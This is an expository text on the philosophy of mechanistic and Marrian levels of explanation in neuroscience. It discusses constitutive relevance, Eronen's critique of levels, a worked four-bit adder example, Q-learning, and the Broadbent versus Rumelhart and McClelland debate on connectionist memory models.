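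Researchers also use "higher" and "lower" levels to mean later and earlier stages. Signals from the eyes reach V1, the primary visual cortex, before they reach MT, an area that responds strongly to motion. Vision scientists call MT a higher-level area, but V1 is not one of its parts. The two areas are successive stages in a causal process, like the layers of a transformer. V1 can therefore affect MT in a way that a component cannot affect the whole it belongs to.

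Levels of control differ from levels of mechanism because the higher level directs the lower one but does not contain it as a part. Craver's *Levels of mechanisms* (2019) gives the examples of bosses and employees, and of queen bees and drones. In *Levels in Biological Organisms* (2022), Bechtel argues that the mechanisms that carry out an organism's activities form hierarchies of parts within parts, whereas the mechanisms that control them often do not form a single chain of command. He compares the two kinds of mechanism in bacterial division and mammalian blood circulation. Marr's levels are levels of realization, which differ from both levels of mechanism and levels of control.

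### Changing the part and changing the whole

The definition of a lower level depends on which parts are components, so researchers need a way to tell components from other parts. Philosophers call the relation that makes a part a component *constitutive relevance*. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test for it, *mutual manipulability*. A part is a component if changing its activity changes the activity of the whole, and changing the activity of the whole changes its activity.

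The ALML neuron illustrates both halves of the test. In a bottom-up experiment, a researcher destroys or silences the neuron, taps the worm on the head, and checks whether it still backs away. In a top-down experiment, the researcher taps the worm and records the neuron's activity while the worm moves. If silencing the neuron prevents the movement and the neuron fires when the movement occurs, this is good evidence that its firing is part of how the worm backs away.

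Either experiment alone could mislead. When someone performs a mental task, blood flow increases in certain brain regions, so blood flow passes the top-down half of the test. Craver argued that it is still not a component, because preventing the increase would not stop the person from performing the task. Conversely, stopping the heart would stop someone from completing words from their first few letters, but giving the person such words does little to the heart. Craver treated the heartbeat as a background condition of this ability rather than a component of it.

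The top-down half of the test had a problem. Craver took his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward, who used it to define causation. To find out whether one thing affects another, an experimenter must change the first without also changing the second by some other route. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but low air pressure produces both. To test whether the barometer causes the storm, the experimenter has to move the needle by hand rather than wait for it to fall.

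Nobody can do the equivalent with the worm, because its backing away consists of the activities of its neurons and muscles. Whatever changes the movement must also change some of these activities, so one cannot first change the movement and then see whether the neurons respond. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter made this objection in 2016, and other critics made similar ones. It means that Craver's account of what the experiments establish cannot be right as it stands, because it requires an impossible intervention. The objection does not discredit the experiments themselves, which biologists carry out all the time.

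### Between the tap and the retreat

Craver and colleagues concede that nobody intervenes on a whole with respect to its parts. In their revised account, the phenomenon is a process that begins with an input, ψ_in, and ends with an output, ψ_out. For the worm, the input is the tap and the output is the backward movement. Researchers used to describe supplying the input as intervening on the whole, but the input is just an ordinary cause of what happens next.

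Three results then count as evidence that the neuron is a component. If the researcher taps the worm while the neuron is silent, the worm fails to back away or does so abnormally. If the researcher stimulates the neuron directly, the worm backs away. And when the worm backs away from a tap, the neuron fires. The neuron's activity must also be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all of these experiments.

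Matching activity is required because a word like "activation" can cover different things. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, while a researcher's stimulation makes it fire steadily 80 times a second. The steady firing may produce a response that the bursts never would. Very strong stimulation can even kill the ALML neuron, which brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot do. Craver and colleagues call experiments that meet all the conditions *matched interlevel experiments*.

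They also argue that these experiments detect what they call causal betweenness. On their account, a part's being constitutively relevant means that its activity lies causally between the input and the output. The tap makes the neuron fire, and the firing helps make the worm back away.

The experiments are enough to establish that something is a component, but a component can fail them. A person's two kidneys both regulate the concentration of the blood, yet removing one may have no visible effect because the other takes over. Pedalling can't move a bicycle without the bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that turns with the pedals. But no one can drive the bicycle forward by stimulating the bracket, since it has no activity of its own to stimulate.

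Baumgartner has also criticized the new account. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (*Ergo*, 2025), he and Casini argue that it gives up what made mutual manipulability interesting, which was Craver's claim that constitutive relevance differs from causation. If researchers now need only find what lies between the tap and the movement, they are looking for causes, and there are established methods for that. Failing the new test also does not settle whether a part belongs to the mechanism, so the test cannot be used to exclude blood flow from the mechanism of a mental task, as Craver had used mutual manipulability to do.

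They also construct a case in which a part passes every test even though it never carries any influence from input to output. Their example is abstract, but it can be restated in terms of temperature. Suppose an input always switches on cell B, and the question is whether cell A is also a component. In the cold, A is on regardless of the input, and the output requires both A and B. At mild temperatures, A can trigger the output but does not respond to the input. In the heat, the input switches A on, but the output depends only on B. A researcher who silences A in the cold, stimulates it at a mild temperature and records from it in the heat will get a positive result each time, even though the input does not produce the output by way of A at any temperature.

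This problem looks fixable. If the researcher must run all three experiments at the same temperature, A fails at least one of them, whatever the temperature. Mutual manipulability already referred to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", and the new test could include a similar clause.

The bicycle bracket is a harder case. Pedalling does not affect the bracket, so it is hard to see how the bracket could lie causally between pedalling and moving. Craver and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the bracket takes part in an event that does lie between them, the turning of the spindle. But gravity and road friction also influence what happens between pedalling and moving, and Baumgartner and Casini object that these would then count as components of cycling. Requiring components to be parts of the bicycle would exclude them, but the new account cannot require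 this, because it defines a phenomenon by its input and output and no longer needs a whole, S, that does something.

Baumgartner and Casini think that bringing S back would bring back the original difficulty. That is not obvious, since the difficulty came from intervening on the whole, and one can say that a bracket is part of a bicycle without intervening on anything. But bringing S back would not help with every mechanism. The erosion of a riverbank has a mechanism, but there is no clear S that does the eroding.

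Their own proposal, the No De-Coupling theory, turns the original objection into a definition. One can separate a barometer from a storm by moving the needle, but one can never separate a phenomenon from all its components, because anything that changes the phenomenon must change at least one of them. Roughly, a component is a member of a smallest set of parts such that every cause of a change in the whole also changes something in the set, however many further causes researchers take into account. Researchers can gather evidence for this only by trying and failing to break the connection. The theory counts both kidneys as components but, perhaps counterintuitively, excludes the bicycle's bracket, because what moves the bicycle leaves the bracket unchanged.

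The choice between these accounts makes no practical difference for the ALML neuron, but it matters for parts that stay the same while the mechanism runs. A trained neural network has many such parts, because its weights normally remain fixed while it processes an input. The bottom-up and top-down experiments also closely resemble the ablation and patching that interpretability researchers use.

### Eronen's case against levels

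The philosopher Markus Eronen raises a more basic doubt about whether mechanists should speak of levels at all, if levels of mechanism are only wholes and their components. The word "level" suggests that things can be at the *same* level, as rooms can be on the same floor. *No Levels, No Problems* (Eronen 2013) and *Levels of Organization* (Eronen 2015) argue that mechanists have no workable account of what it is for things to be at the same level.

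His main example is the retina, where two types of cell, rods and cones, turn light into electrical signals. Craver had suggested that two things are at the same level only if they are components in the same mechanism and neither is a component in the other. If this condition is also sufficient, a rod is at the same level as a cone, as expected. But the rod is also at the same level as an ion channel inside that cone, since neither is a component in the other. The channel is at a lower level than the cone, so the rod is at the same level as two things that are at different levels.

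One could try to avoid this by comparing only direct components, which belong to a mechanism without belonging to any smaller component in it. But then ion channels of the same type, doing the same job in rods and cones, would not be at the same level, because they are direct components of different cells. The outer segment of a rod, which may contain billions of light-sensitive molecules, would be at the same level as a single sodium ion, despite being at least ten million times larger. Craver's own example, in his 2007 book, divides spatial memory into four levels, with all the molecules on one and all the cells on another. Comparing only direct components would rule out this division, because the hierarchy would branch repeatedly and have no single molecular level.

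Eronen also finds a conflict with Craver and Bechtel's view that causes operate only within a level. When a rod releases glutamate, the glutamate binds to a receptor on a neighbouring cell. The glutamate molecules and the binding sites are parts of different components, so on the strict reading they are not at the same level, yet they interact.

Eronen proposes replacing levels with composition, meaning which components make up which wholes, and scale, meaning how large things are or how fast they act. The ion channels in rods and cones are on the same scale, and each is a component of its own cell. Eronen thinks "level" adds nothing to that description. He also doubts that neuroscientists depend on the word. In about 16,500 papers that *The Journal of Neuroscience* published between 2004 and 2014, he found "cellular level" in 572, "molecular level" in 269 and "behavioral level" in 212. These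 counts are weak evidence, since a paper can explain a cell by its molecules without using the word "level", and Eronen agrees that scientists' vocabulary does not settle the matter.

The mechanists responded mostly by giving up the idea of sameness of level. Craver told Eronen that he no longer thought a criterion for being at the same level was necessary, and in 2015 he wrote that sameness of level has no significance for levels of mechanism. Mechanists need to know only when things are at different levels, and the definition in terms of components settles that. This also removes the conflict over causation. Lewis's argument rules out causation between a whole and its own parts because they overlap. A glutamate molecule and a binding site do not overlap, so they can interact whether or not anyone puts them on the same level. Craver and Bechtel's claim that causes stay within a level then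 has to mean only that there is no causation between a whole and its components.

Eronen replies that an account on which things can never be at the same level is no longer about levels. Povich and Craver describe their account as a "distillate" of the ordinary scientific concept, keeping only the part that matters for explanation. The two sides agree about how wholes relate to their components, and their remaining dispute is mainly about the word "level".

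It is less clear whether scale can replace levels for other purposes. In their introduction to the essay collection *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) object that scale is too inflexible, because it puts everything in a single order, while explanations at different levels often have no such order. For instance, scale does answer the question about the hippocampus and the horse, since the hippocampus is smaller, but this difference in size explains nothing about how either of them works.

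## How the two kinds of level relate

Marr's levels and levels of mechanism are easy to confuse, because both can lead from an ability such as remembering down to something about neurons. They can usually be told apart by what an explanation describes when it goes down a level. In Marr's scheme it describes the same object in a new way, while with levels of mechanism it describes a working part of that object.

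Craver therefore counts Marr's levels as levels of realization, because the hardware realizes the algorithm and, in the right context, the algorithm realizes the computation. Kersten, West and Brook, in *Leveling the Field*, treat Marr's levels as perspectives for inquiry, so the relation holds between theories, not between properties of the system. They think levels of mechanism are partly in the world, because the components really exist, but which components form a level depends on what the investigator wants to explain. The test works on either view, because two theories of an adding machine are about the same machine, and two of its properties belong to the same machine.

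### A circuit that adds 6 and 7

A four-bit adder is a circuit that adds two binary numbers of four digits each. The columns of a binary number are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 6 is 0110 and 7 is 0111. The circuit adds them from right to left, as one would on paper:

| | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit of 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit of 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
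| Digit of the sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry to the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

The circuit contains four one-bit adders in a row, one for each column. Each receives two digits and the carry from the adder on its right, and produces a digit of the sum and a carry for the adder on its left. Each one-bit adder contains five logic gates, small circuits that output 1 or 0 depending on their inputs. Two are XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. Two are AND gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the last is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

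In the fours column, both digits and the incoming carry are 1. The first XOR gate compares the two digits and gives 0. The second compares that 0 with the carry and gives 1, which is the sum's digit in this column. One AND gate takes the two digits and gives 1. The other takes the carry and the first XOR gate's 0 and gives 0. The OR gate combines the AND gates' outputs into a carry of 1.

Each gate consists of transistors, which act here as switches that a voltage opens or closes. A common AND gate design uses six. The adder, one-bit adder, gate and transistor therefore form four levels of mechanism, and each item after the first is a working part of the one before it.

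Marr's questions, by contrast, are all about the whole adder. Suppose it belongs to a museum's visitor counter and receives the number of people who came in by each of two doors. It computes the sum of two numbers between 0 and 15. Addition is the right computation because each visitor comes in by only one door, so six people at one and seven at the other make thirteen inside. The adder writes the numbers in binary and adds them column by column, carrying to the left. It is made of silicon, arranged as transistors and wires.

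The same questions apply to the one-bit adder in the fours column. It computes how many of its three inputs are 1 and outputs the count as a two-digit binary number, so three 1s give 11. The right-hand digit goes into the sum and the left-hand digit is the carry. The adder should count the 1s because a binary column has room for only one digit, and the next column must take the rest. Its procedure is the sequence of XOR, AND and OR operations, and its material is again silicon.

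Marr's questions can be asked again about the one-bit adder, as with the carrying circuit in the cash register, and the answer to "why" changes most. The reason for the whole adder's computation has to do with doors and visitors, while the reason for the one-bit adder's computation is found one level of mechanism up, in the procedure that the whole adder follows.

### One part and all the parts

Povich and Craver trace part of the confusion between the two kinds of level to the usual diagram of a mechanism, which shows the whole at the top and its components, joined by arrows, underneath. The diagram depicts two relations at once. One is the part-whole relation between the whole's activity and the activity of each component, and this is the only relation they call a mechanistic level. The other is the relation between the whole's activity and the organized activity of *all* the components,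 where the same object is described in two ways. They put Marr's levels in this whole-whole category.

In the adder, one part contributes to adding 6 and 7 by handling the fours column. But when all four one-bit adders handle their columns in order and pass on their carries, that combined activity *is* the circuit adding 6 and 7. An algorithm describes the whole adder, but it is easy to mistake for a list of parts because each of its steps may be the work of one component.

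The steps need not match the parts, though. An engineer can build an adder with a single one-bit adder that handles the ones column, stores the carry, then handles the twos column, and so on. This circuit follows the same column-by-column procedure, but one part performs all four steps.

Povich and Craver use a mousetrap to show how close the whole-whole relation is. Once the trigger has gone down, the catch has slid and the bar has completed its arc, the trap has fired, and nothing further has to happen. One cannot imagine identical traps all going through these motions in the same conditions while only 30% of them fire. A cause, however, may produce its effect only some of the time, even in the same conditions.

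They still hesitate to call the whole's activity identical to the organized activity of its parts, because a whole can persist while its material changes. If a chess player loses a rook and puts a biscuit in its place, the game continues with the same rook in a different material. A kidney likewise exchanges its matter over a lifetime. They prefer to say that the parts' organized activity "exhaustively constitutes" what the whole does at a given time. The same caution applies to the museum's adder, which remains the same adder when a burnt-out transistor is replaced, even though its collection of parts has changed.

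Some authors use "realization" for a relation that involves parts. In *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses it for the relation between the properties of parts and the properties of the whole. He holds that the parts together do everything the whole does, so his usage is close to Povich and Craver's whole-whole relation. He does not mean that each part realizes the whole.

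### Three changes to the adder

Suppose the engineer replaces the transistors with relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. The relay adder follows the same procedure and gives the same sums, so only one of Marr's three descriptions changes, the one of the material. The circuit still has four one-bit adders with five gates each, but the gates now consist of coils, springs and contacts, so the levels of mechanism change only below the gates.

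Relays are also much slower, so whether the relay adder "does the same thing" as the transistor adder depends on how detailed the description of their activity is. Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that many supposed cases of multiple realizability depend on describing the activity coarsely and the mechanism finely. Describing both in equal detail weakens the case for one activity having many mechanisms.

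Next, suppose the engineer replaces the adding circuit with a table. Two four-digit binary numbers have eight digits in total, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and the engineer can work out all the sums in advance and store them. The digits 0110 0111, read as a single binary number, pick out row 103, which holds the answer 13. The device still computes sums, and the museum wants them for the same reason, but the device now looks up each answer instead of adding and carrying digits. It may be made of the same silicon as before, but its working parts differ starting at the first level below the whole, where a store of 256 rows and a circuit for selecting one of them have replaced the one-bit adders.

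The third change leaves the circuit alone and reverses how its voltages are read. Engineers usually read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, but they could do the opposite. When the original adder receives the voltages for 6 and 7, someone using the reversed labels reads 1001 and 1000, or 9 and 8. The output voltages, with the final carry in front, read 10010, or 18. The circuit holds the carry into the ones column at a low voltage, which now counts as a 1, so every result is one more than the sum. With the same parts and the same voltages, the device now computes *x* + *y* + 1. Its AND gates have become OR gates, since their output now reads 0 only when both inputs read 0.

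| Change | Function computed | Procedure | Material | Working parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays for transistors | Same | Same | Different | Different below the gates |
| A table for the circuit | Same | Different | Can be the same | Different just below the whole |
| Reversed labels | Different | Same columns, but the carry starts at 1 | Same | Physically the same |

Harbecke (2020), in *The methodological role of mechanistic-computational models in cognitive science*, takes a similar case from Shagrir (2001), in which the same gates compute AND, OR or XOR depending on how one assigns digits to voltages. What the numbers stand for can also change which function is computed, even when the digits stay fixed. Craver points out that a procedure for subtraction carries out division if its numbers stand for logarithms. Similarly, if the adder's numbers stand for powers of 2, then the inputs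 6 and 7 stand for 64 and 128, and the output 13 stands for 8,192, the product of 64 and 128.

Relabelling a circuit changes the answer to Marr's first question without changing any physical fact about the circuit. This makes it difficult to turn Marr's levels into levels of mechanism with some details left out.

### Are functional explanations unfinished mechanisms?

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones, a method philosophers call functional analysis. For example, they might explain how someone keeps a phone number in mind by dividing the task into hearing the digits, repeating them silently and reading them back. Similarly, the adder's ability to add can be divided into totaling each column and passing on the carry. On the traditional view, such an explanation can be complete without identifying the parts that carry out these steps.

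Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, reject this view. They hold that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism, with some of the structure left out. Adding the missing details, such as which component totals the fours column and how it connects to its neighbours, turns the analysis into a full mechanistic explanation. In a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychological explanation is not autonomous, because psychologists and neuroscientists describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

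According to Barberis, Piccinini and Craver argue against two claims: that functional and mechanistic explanations are distinct kinds, and that they are autonomous from each other. Explanations can be autonomous only if they are distinct, so if Piccinini and Craver can show that the two kinds are not distinct, the explanations are not autonomous either.

There is good reason to tie functional analyses to parts. The analysis "It totals each column and passes on the carry" predicts every sum that the lookup table gives, but it is false of the table, because nothing in that device carries. To know whether the analysis is true, we have to know something about what happens inside the device. The critics mostly accept this. In the 2011 paper *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Weiskopf grants that cognitive models share features with models of mechanisms, but denies that they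 are in general models of mechanisms.

Rumana (2025) discusses, in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, an example that the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used against the thesis. In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number, and asked whether it had been on the list. They answered equally fast whether the answer was yes or no. If people stopped searching when they found a match, they should have been faster when the number was on the list. Sternberg concluded that they check the whole list every time. This explains why the two response times are equal, and it is hard to see what naming the brain regions involved would add.

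Similarly, the adder takes longer to settle on 15 + 1 than on 8 + 7, because a carry has to travel through all four columns in the first sum and there are no carries in the second. This explanation holds whether the adder is built from transistors or relays. But to explain why an addition takes a few billionths of a second instead of several thousandths, we need to know what the adder is made of.

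Rumana concedes that the sketch argument fails for questions like Sternberg's, about why one thing happened and not another, and for explanations of general types of behaviour. She defends it only for the complete explanation of a single event, which has to include everything that made any difference to it. This saves the argument but leaves it with little application in psychology, since psychologists seldom try to explain everything about why one person pressed one lever on one occasion.

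In her view, even this narrower argument may fail, depending on what a task is. Sternberg's instructions and the contents of the list determined which answers were correct, and neither is part of anyone's brain. Suppose a fault in the adder makes it answer 1001 to 6 + 7. The circuit is doing what its damaged parts cause it to do, and the result is a mistake only by the rules of arithmetic. If tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, a functional analysis that explains how people get the right answer describes something outside the mechanism. Rumana favours this view of tasks but presents her conclusion as conditional, because others define a task by what a mechanism does or has evolved to do.

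In another post, *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, Piccinini calls Marr's distinction "a mess". He argues that Marr had too few levels and misunderstood how they relate. A computer has processors, which contain units for arithmetic and memory, which contain logic circuits, which contain gates. Marr's questions arise at each of these levels. Piccinini also denies that algorithm and implementation can be cleanly separated, because one has to know a good deal about a machine to know which algorithms it can run. On his view, there are only more or less detailed descriptions of the intermediate steps, at many levels of mechanism.

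The adder supports the first point, since Marr's questions apply again to its parts, but it gives less support to the second. Although in many cases there may be no obvious place to stop adding detail, replacing the adder's transistors with relays preserves the procedure, while replacing the circuit with a table does not. That difference is real even if we need knowledge of the hardware to discover it.

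Bechtel and Shagrir defend all three of Marr's perspectives, although Bechtel is a leading mechanist. They think the algorithmic perspective is valuable because it identifies patterns of organization that work the same way in many materials. In one such pattern, two components suppress each other. In models, this arrangement can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input falls well below that strength. Biologists have repeatedly found the arrangement in the networks that regulate genes, but this behavior does not depend on which genes are involved or even on whether the components are genes.

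A defender of sketches can reply that a mechanism includes its organization, so a diagram of the switch is a mechanistic description that leaves out the names of the genes. That seems right, but the word "sketch" is misleading because it implies that the diagram is unfinished. Naming the genes in one cell would make the diagram less informative to someone who asks why so many different cells contain this kind of switch.

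The computational perspective is harder to treat as a sketch because, as with the eye-movement network, part of the "why" lies outside the system. Even a full description of the circuit would not include the museum's two doors. Mechanists sometimes explain a part by what it contributes to a larger mechanism, and this works well for the one-bit adder. It is less clear that this works for the whole adder, where one must explain why adding these inputs gives the right number of visitors.

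### One hierarchy or two?

Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir (2019), in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, argue that a computer's levels do not form a single hierarchy of wholes and parts from the machine down to its atoms, even if its parts compute and have computing parts of their own. They use "implementation" for a mapping from the states of an abstract computing system to sets of physical states. In their example, 0 corresponds to any voltage from 0 to 5 volts and 1 to any voltage from 5 to 10, but the voltages are not parts of the digits.

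The transistors in one of the adder's AND gates explain mechanistically why the output voltage is high when both input voltages are high. They explain why the output is 1 when both inputs are 1 only if one adds the rule that matches digits with voltages, and this rule is not a relation between a whole and its parts. The problem also arises higher up, with a one-bit adder. Gates are "below" the adder as its computing parts, while wires and voltages are "below" it in a different sense, because they carry out its computation.

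Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir consider two solutions. One is a single hierarchy in which every level contains both digits and voltages. This suits the idea that computational explanations are sketches, which become complete when someone adds the physical properties. But if the computational description only repeats part of the physical one, it becomes redundant once the physical one is available. If it adds something, such as how the computation fits the environment, we still have to explain how the two relate at every level.

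The alternative is to keep two hierarchies, connected by a mapping. The computational hierarchy describes the adder, its one-bit adders and its gates by the digits they handle. The physical hierarchy describes the same devices by their voltages and continues past the gates to the transistors. This makes it easy to say that a brain and a computer perform the same computation, since one computational hierarchy can map onto different physical ones.

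They test both pictures on research into how people and animals learn from rewards. In a model called Q-learning, the learner keeps an estimate *V* of the reward that each action brings. After choosing an action and receiving a reward *R*, it works out a prediction error and corrects the estimate:

error = *R* − *V*

new *V* = *V* + α × error

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If a lever has an estimated value of 4, pays 10, and α is 0.1, the error is 6 and the new estimate is 4.6. The learner then chooses its next action by a rule that favours high values but sometimes tries the others:

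probability of action *i* = exp(β*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*V*ⱼ)

With two levers worth 1 and 0, the learner picks the better one about 73% of the time if β is 1 and about 95% if β is 3.

The model breaks down into parts without any mention of a brain. Choosing and updating are its two main components, and the prediction error is a component of updating. Neuroscientists have separately looked for the places where the brain does these things. They have linked prediction errors to dopamine neurons in the midbrain, the values of actions to the striatum, and the choice between actions to the pallidum. (The last two are regions deep in the brain.)

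Elber-Dorozko and her co-author conclude that this research fits either one hierarchy or two. Some of it looks like work on two. Mathematicians have studied Q-learning without considering neurons, and anatomists have studied the same brain regions without considering Q-learning. Researchers have also looked for a neural counterpart of the learning rate before anyone had firmly established one for the larger calculation it belongs to, whereas someone taking a physical mechanism apart would normally start with the whole. But physical findings also influence which model researchers accept. Reports that neurons in the striatum represent the values of actions counted in favour of Q-learning and against models that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, although Elber-Dorozko later questioned that evidence with another colleague.

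Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir are firmer in rejecting the idea that computational models are partial descriptions of the physical mechanism. One team shifted animals' choices by stimulating neurons in the striatum, and interpreted the stimulation as imitating a change in the value of an action. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir argue that if the model were only an incomplete account of causes, nobody would need it to interpret an experiment that had just revealed a cause. This argument is hasty, because the experiment established one causal link, and the model connects that link to the animal's history of rewards, which a more complete account of the physical causes might also do. The example shows that the model is useful now, but someone who thinks it is a partial description of the mechanism can accept that.

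In *No computation without implementation*, Kuokkanen thinks some objections to a single hierarchy fail. Scientists leave out details for many reasons besides ignorance, so a computational description can remain useful even when all the details are known. But he sees a deeper problem with the single hierarchy, which is that removing details from a physical description only leaves a shorter physical description. Leaving out a transistor's colour, weight and size, or any other detail, never turns "between 5 and 10 volts" into "1". That takes a rule connecting voltages with digits, and such a rule seems to split the single hierarchy into two. The adder with reversed labels supports him, because the same voltages gave two different sums.

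### Marr's questions at every level of mechanism

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. Henry Markram, a former co-director of the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, hoped to learn how the brain works by building accurate models of its structure. Haim Sompolinsky, a theorist, replied that such simulations would be hard to interpret without a theory of what the brain computes. Harbecke sees their disagreement as one between the two ideals of explanation that Craver and Marr represent, and he proposes to combine these ideals.

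He proposes that a satisfactory explanation of a cognitive system must describe its mechanism at several levels and, for at least several of those levels, state what the system computes there and by what algorithm. It must also show which physical parts carry out which parts of the computation. His diagram resembles a bookcase, with the levels of mechanism as the upright back and a computational analysis as a shelf at each level. The adder already has such an explanation, with computational analyses of the whole circuit, the one-bit adder and the gates.

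Harbecke argues that each ideal is inadequate by itself. Marr's theory of edge detection assigns a computation to the retina and parts of the visual brain, but this is too coarse to give much idea of how a particular drug or genetic defect would affect someone's sight. Predicting that requires knowledge of the cells and their chemistry. A purely mechanistic account, however, could trace every signal from the eye to the visual cortex without showing that the system finds the edges of objects. Harbecke contrasts this with the heart, where a full description of the mechanism and its place in the body does seem to explain what the heart does.

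The weak point is his claim about how much the environment determines. He holds that if changes in light were no longer related to edges, a retina with the same inputs and outputs might no longer compute Marr's function. On Egan's reading of Marr, it would still compute that function, and only the explanation of why this helps the animal would fail. Egan's answer is attractive because the museum adder would still add if visitors began coming in through a third door, just as the cash register would still add in a world with different ideas about prices.

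Relabelling makes the opposite answer attractive, because the physical facts about the circuit leave open whether it computes *x* + *y* or *x* + *y* + 1. Piccinini replies to arguments of this kind that one can settle which function the circuit computes by finding out which of its effects matter in its context. If the output drives a display that shows 13 when it receives these voltages, the usual labels are correct. Harbecke answers that this only extends the mechanism to include the display. One can change a mechanism only by causally affecting it, but in his view a change in the distant environment can alter what a system computes without causally affecting the mechanism. Both accept that one has to look beyond the circuit, but they disagree about whether causal relations are enough.

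Harbecke accepts that, on his view, a vacuum cleaner could count as a cognitive system if someone used the unpredictable patterns in its dust to supply random numbers for a task that required them. Those who find this absurd will want a stricter account of computation than one that depends on the task.

He also gives no rule for how far down the levels of mechanism computational descriptions should go, though he thinks it implausible that a psychologist needs one for every molecule or atom. Piccinini holds that computation in a digital computer ends at the logic gates, whose transistors have a mechanism but do not themselves compute. Engineers know where that point is because they designed the gates to handle digits, but nobody designed the brain's components in this way. The neuron is not an obvious stopping point, since Bechtel and Shagrir note that molecular biologists increasingly describe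 the molecules that control genes as carrying information for the cell to process.

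## The claim that connectionism is only implementation

The idea that neural networks belong to the mind's implementation and not to its psychology is older than Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper. In 1985 the psychologist Donald Broadbent used Marr's levels to argue this about one model of human memory.

### Broadbent's objection to a memory model

McClelland and Rumelhart proposed the model in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (1985) to explain two apparently conflicting sets of findings. In some experiments, people who had studied many examples of a category responded best to its prototype, or central example, rather than to the examples they had seen. In others, they responded best to the examples they had seen. Some psychologists concluded that memory stores an average, and others that it stores every experience separately.

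McClelland and Rumelhart's model does neither. It consists of groups of units, and each unit connects to every other unit in its group. An experience produces a pattern of activation across the units, and the memory of it is a small change in the weights of their connections. Each unit receives some input from outside the group and some from its neighbours, and the model compares the two. If a unit gets an input of 1 from outside and only 0.4 from its neighbours, the difference is 0.6, and the model adjusts the weights so that the neighbours supply more next time. Later, when the group receives part of the pattern, the connections bring back the rest.

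Every experience changes the same weights, so what many experiences have in common builds up, while their differences tend to cancel out. In simulations, the model responded most strongly to the prototype when it had been trained on many different examples, or on examples close to the prototype. When it had been trained on only a few examples, all far from the prototype, it responded most strongly to those examples. People in the experiments showed much the same pattern.

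Broadbent's comment, *A question of levels* (1985), accepted that memory is probably distributed in this way. According to *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985), he objected that this is a fact about physiology. He held that psychological theories belong at Marr's computational level, and that psychological experiments cannot show whether the brain spreads a memory over many connections or keeps it in one place, because that is a question about implementation.

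Broadbent also argued that the two kinds of memory have equal computing power, since a system with separate records can compute anything a distributed system can. He thought existing theories could account for the evidence, too. In one of these, John Morton's logogen model of 1969, each word has its own detector, a logogen, that gathers evidence for the word's presence. Seeing a word makes it easier to recognize the next time, but the benefit depends partly on whether the word returns in the same form. To explain this, some theorists had given each word several logogens, for instance one for print and one for speech. Broadbent pointed out that the extra logogens were unnecessary, because the benefit might arise along the whole pathway that processes the word instead of in the logogen.

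### Rumelhart and McClelland's reply

Rumelhart and McClelland answered that Broadbent had recognized only two of Marr's three levels, the computational and the implementational, and had overlooked the level of representation and algorithm. They placed both the logogen model and their own at that level. Psychologists measure how long people take, which problems they find hard, and how their performance declines under poor conditions. A theory that states only which function people compute makes no predictions about any of this. The two models compete because both concern how people store and retrieve information, and experiments can help to choose between them.

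Two models can have equal computing power and still be different psychological theories. Rumelhart and McClelland use sorting as an example. To put 1,000 names in alphabetical order, one can compare every name with every other, which takes 499,500 comparisons, or repeatedly merge short sorted lists into longer ones, which takes about 10,000. Both procedures produce the same list, but a psychologist who wanted to know how people sort names would treat them as different theories. Two models can also make the same predictions about an experiment without one implementing the other, because they may be rival sets of assumptions that happen to agree in that case.

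McClelland and Rumelhart had already described differences that experiments might detect. The closest competing theories held that memory keeps a separate record of each experience and combines the records only at recall. In the distributed model, experiences combine as soon as they are stored. McClelland and Rumelhart accepted that convincing evidence of separate storage would refute their model. They also noted that people learn more from practice spread over time than from the same amount done all at once. This is expected if learning corrects errors, because someone who has forgotten a little has a larger error to correct. The existing separate-record theories instead assumed that memory copies each event, whatever the person already knows.

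Many of Rumelhart and McClelland's colleagues had a different idea of levels, taken from programming. Programmers usually write in a language such as Pascal, whose commands are fairly easy for people to read. A program called a compiler translates the commands into assembly code, a long list of the machine's basic instructions. On this analogy, the logogen model is the Pascal program and the distributed model is the assembly code. The distributed model might be correct, but psychologists could say the same thing more simply in the higher-level language.

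Rumelhart and McClelland thought this analogy misleading. Pascal and assembly code correspond exactly only because a compiler produced the assembly code from the Pascal. Assembly code that a programmer writes directly may match no Pascal program, since compiling Pascal yields only a small fraction of the possible assembly programs. No compiler produced the brain's low-level processes from a psychological theory, so there is no reason to expect the two to match exactly.

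Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had suggested to them. Newtonian mechanics describes whole objects and ignores most of their internal structure. It makes the same predictions as quantum field theory over a wide range and is much easier to use, but it fails in some situations, where physicists need the more fundamental theory. They thought that logogens and prototypes were similar approximations. In the logogen model, a theorist has to decide whether a word has one logogen or three. In the distributed model, something that behaves like a logogen emerges from the interaction of many units, so a word can have the equivalent of half a logogen.

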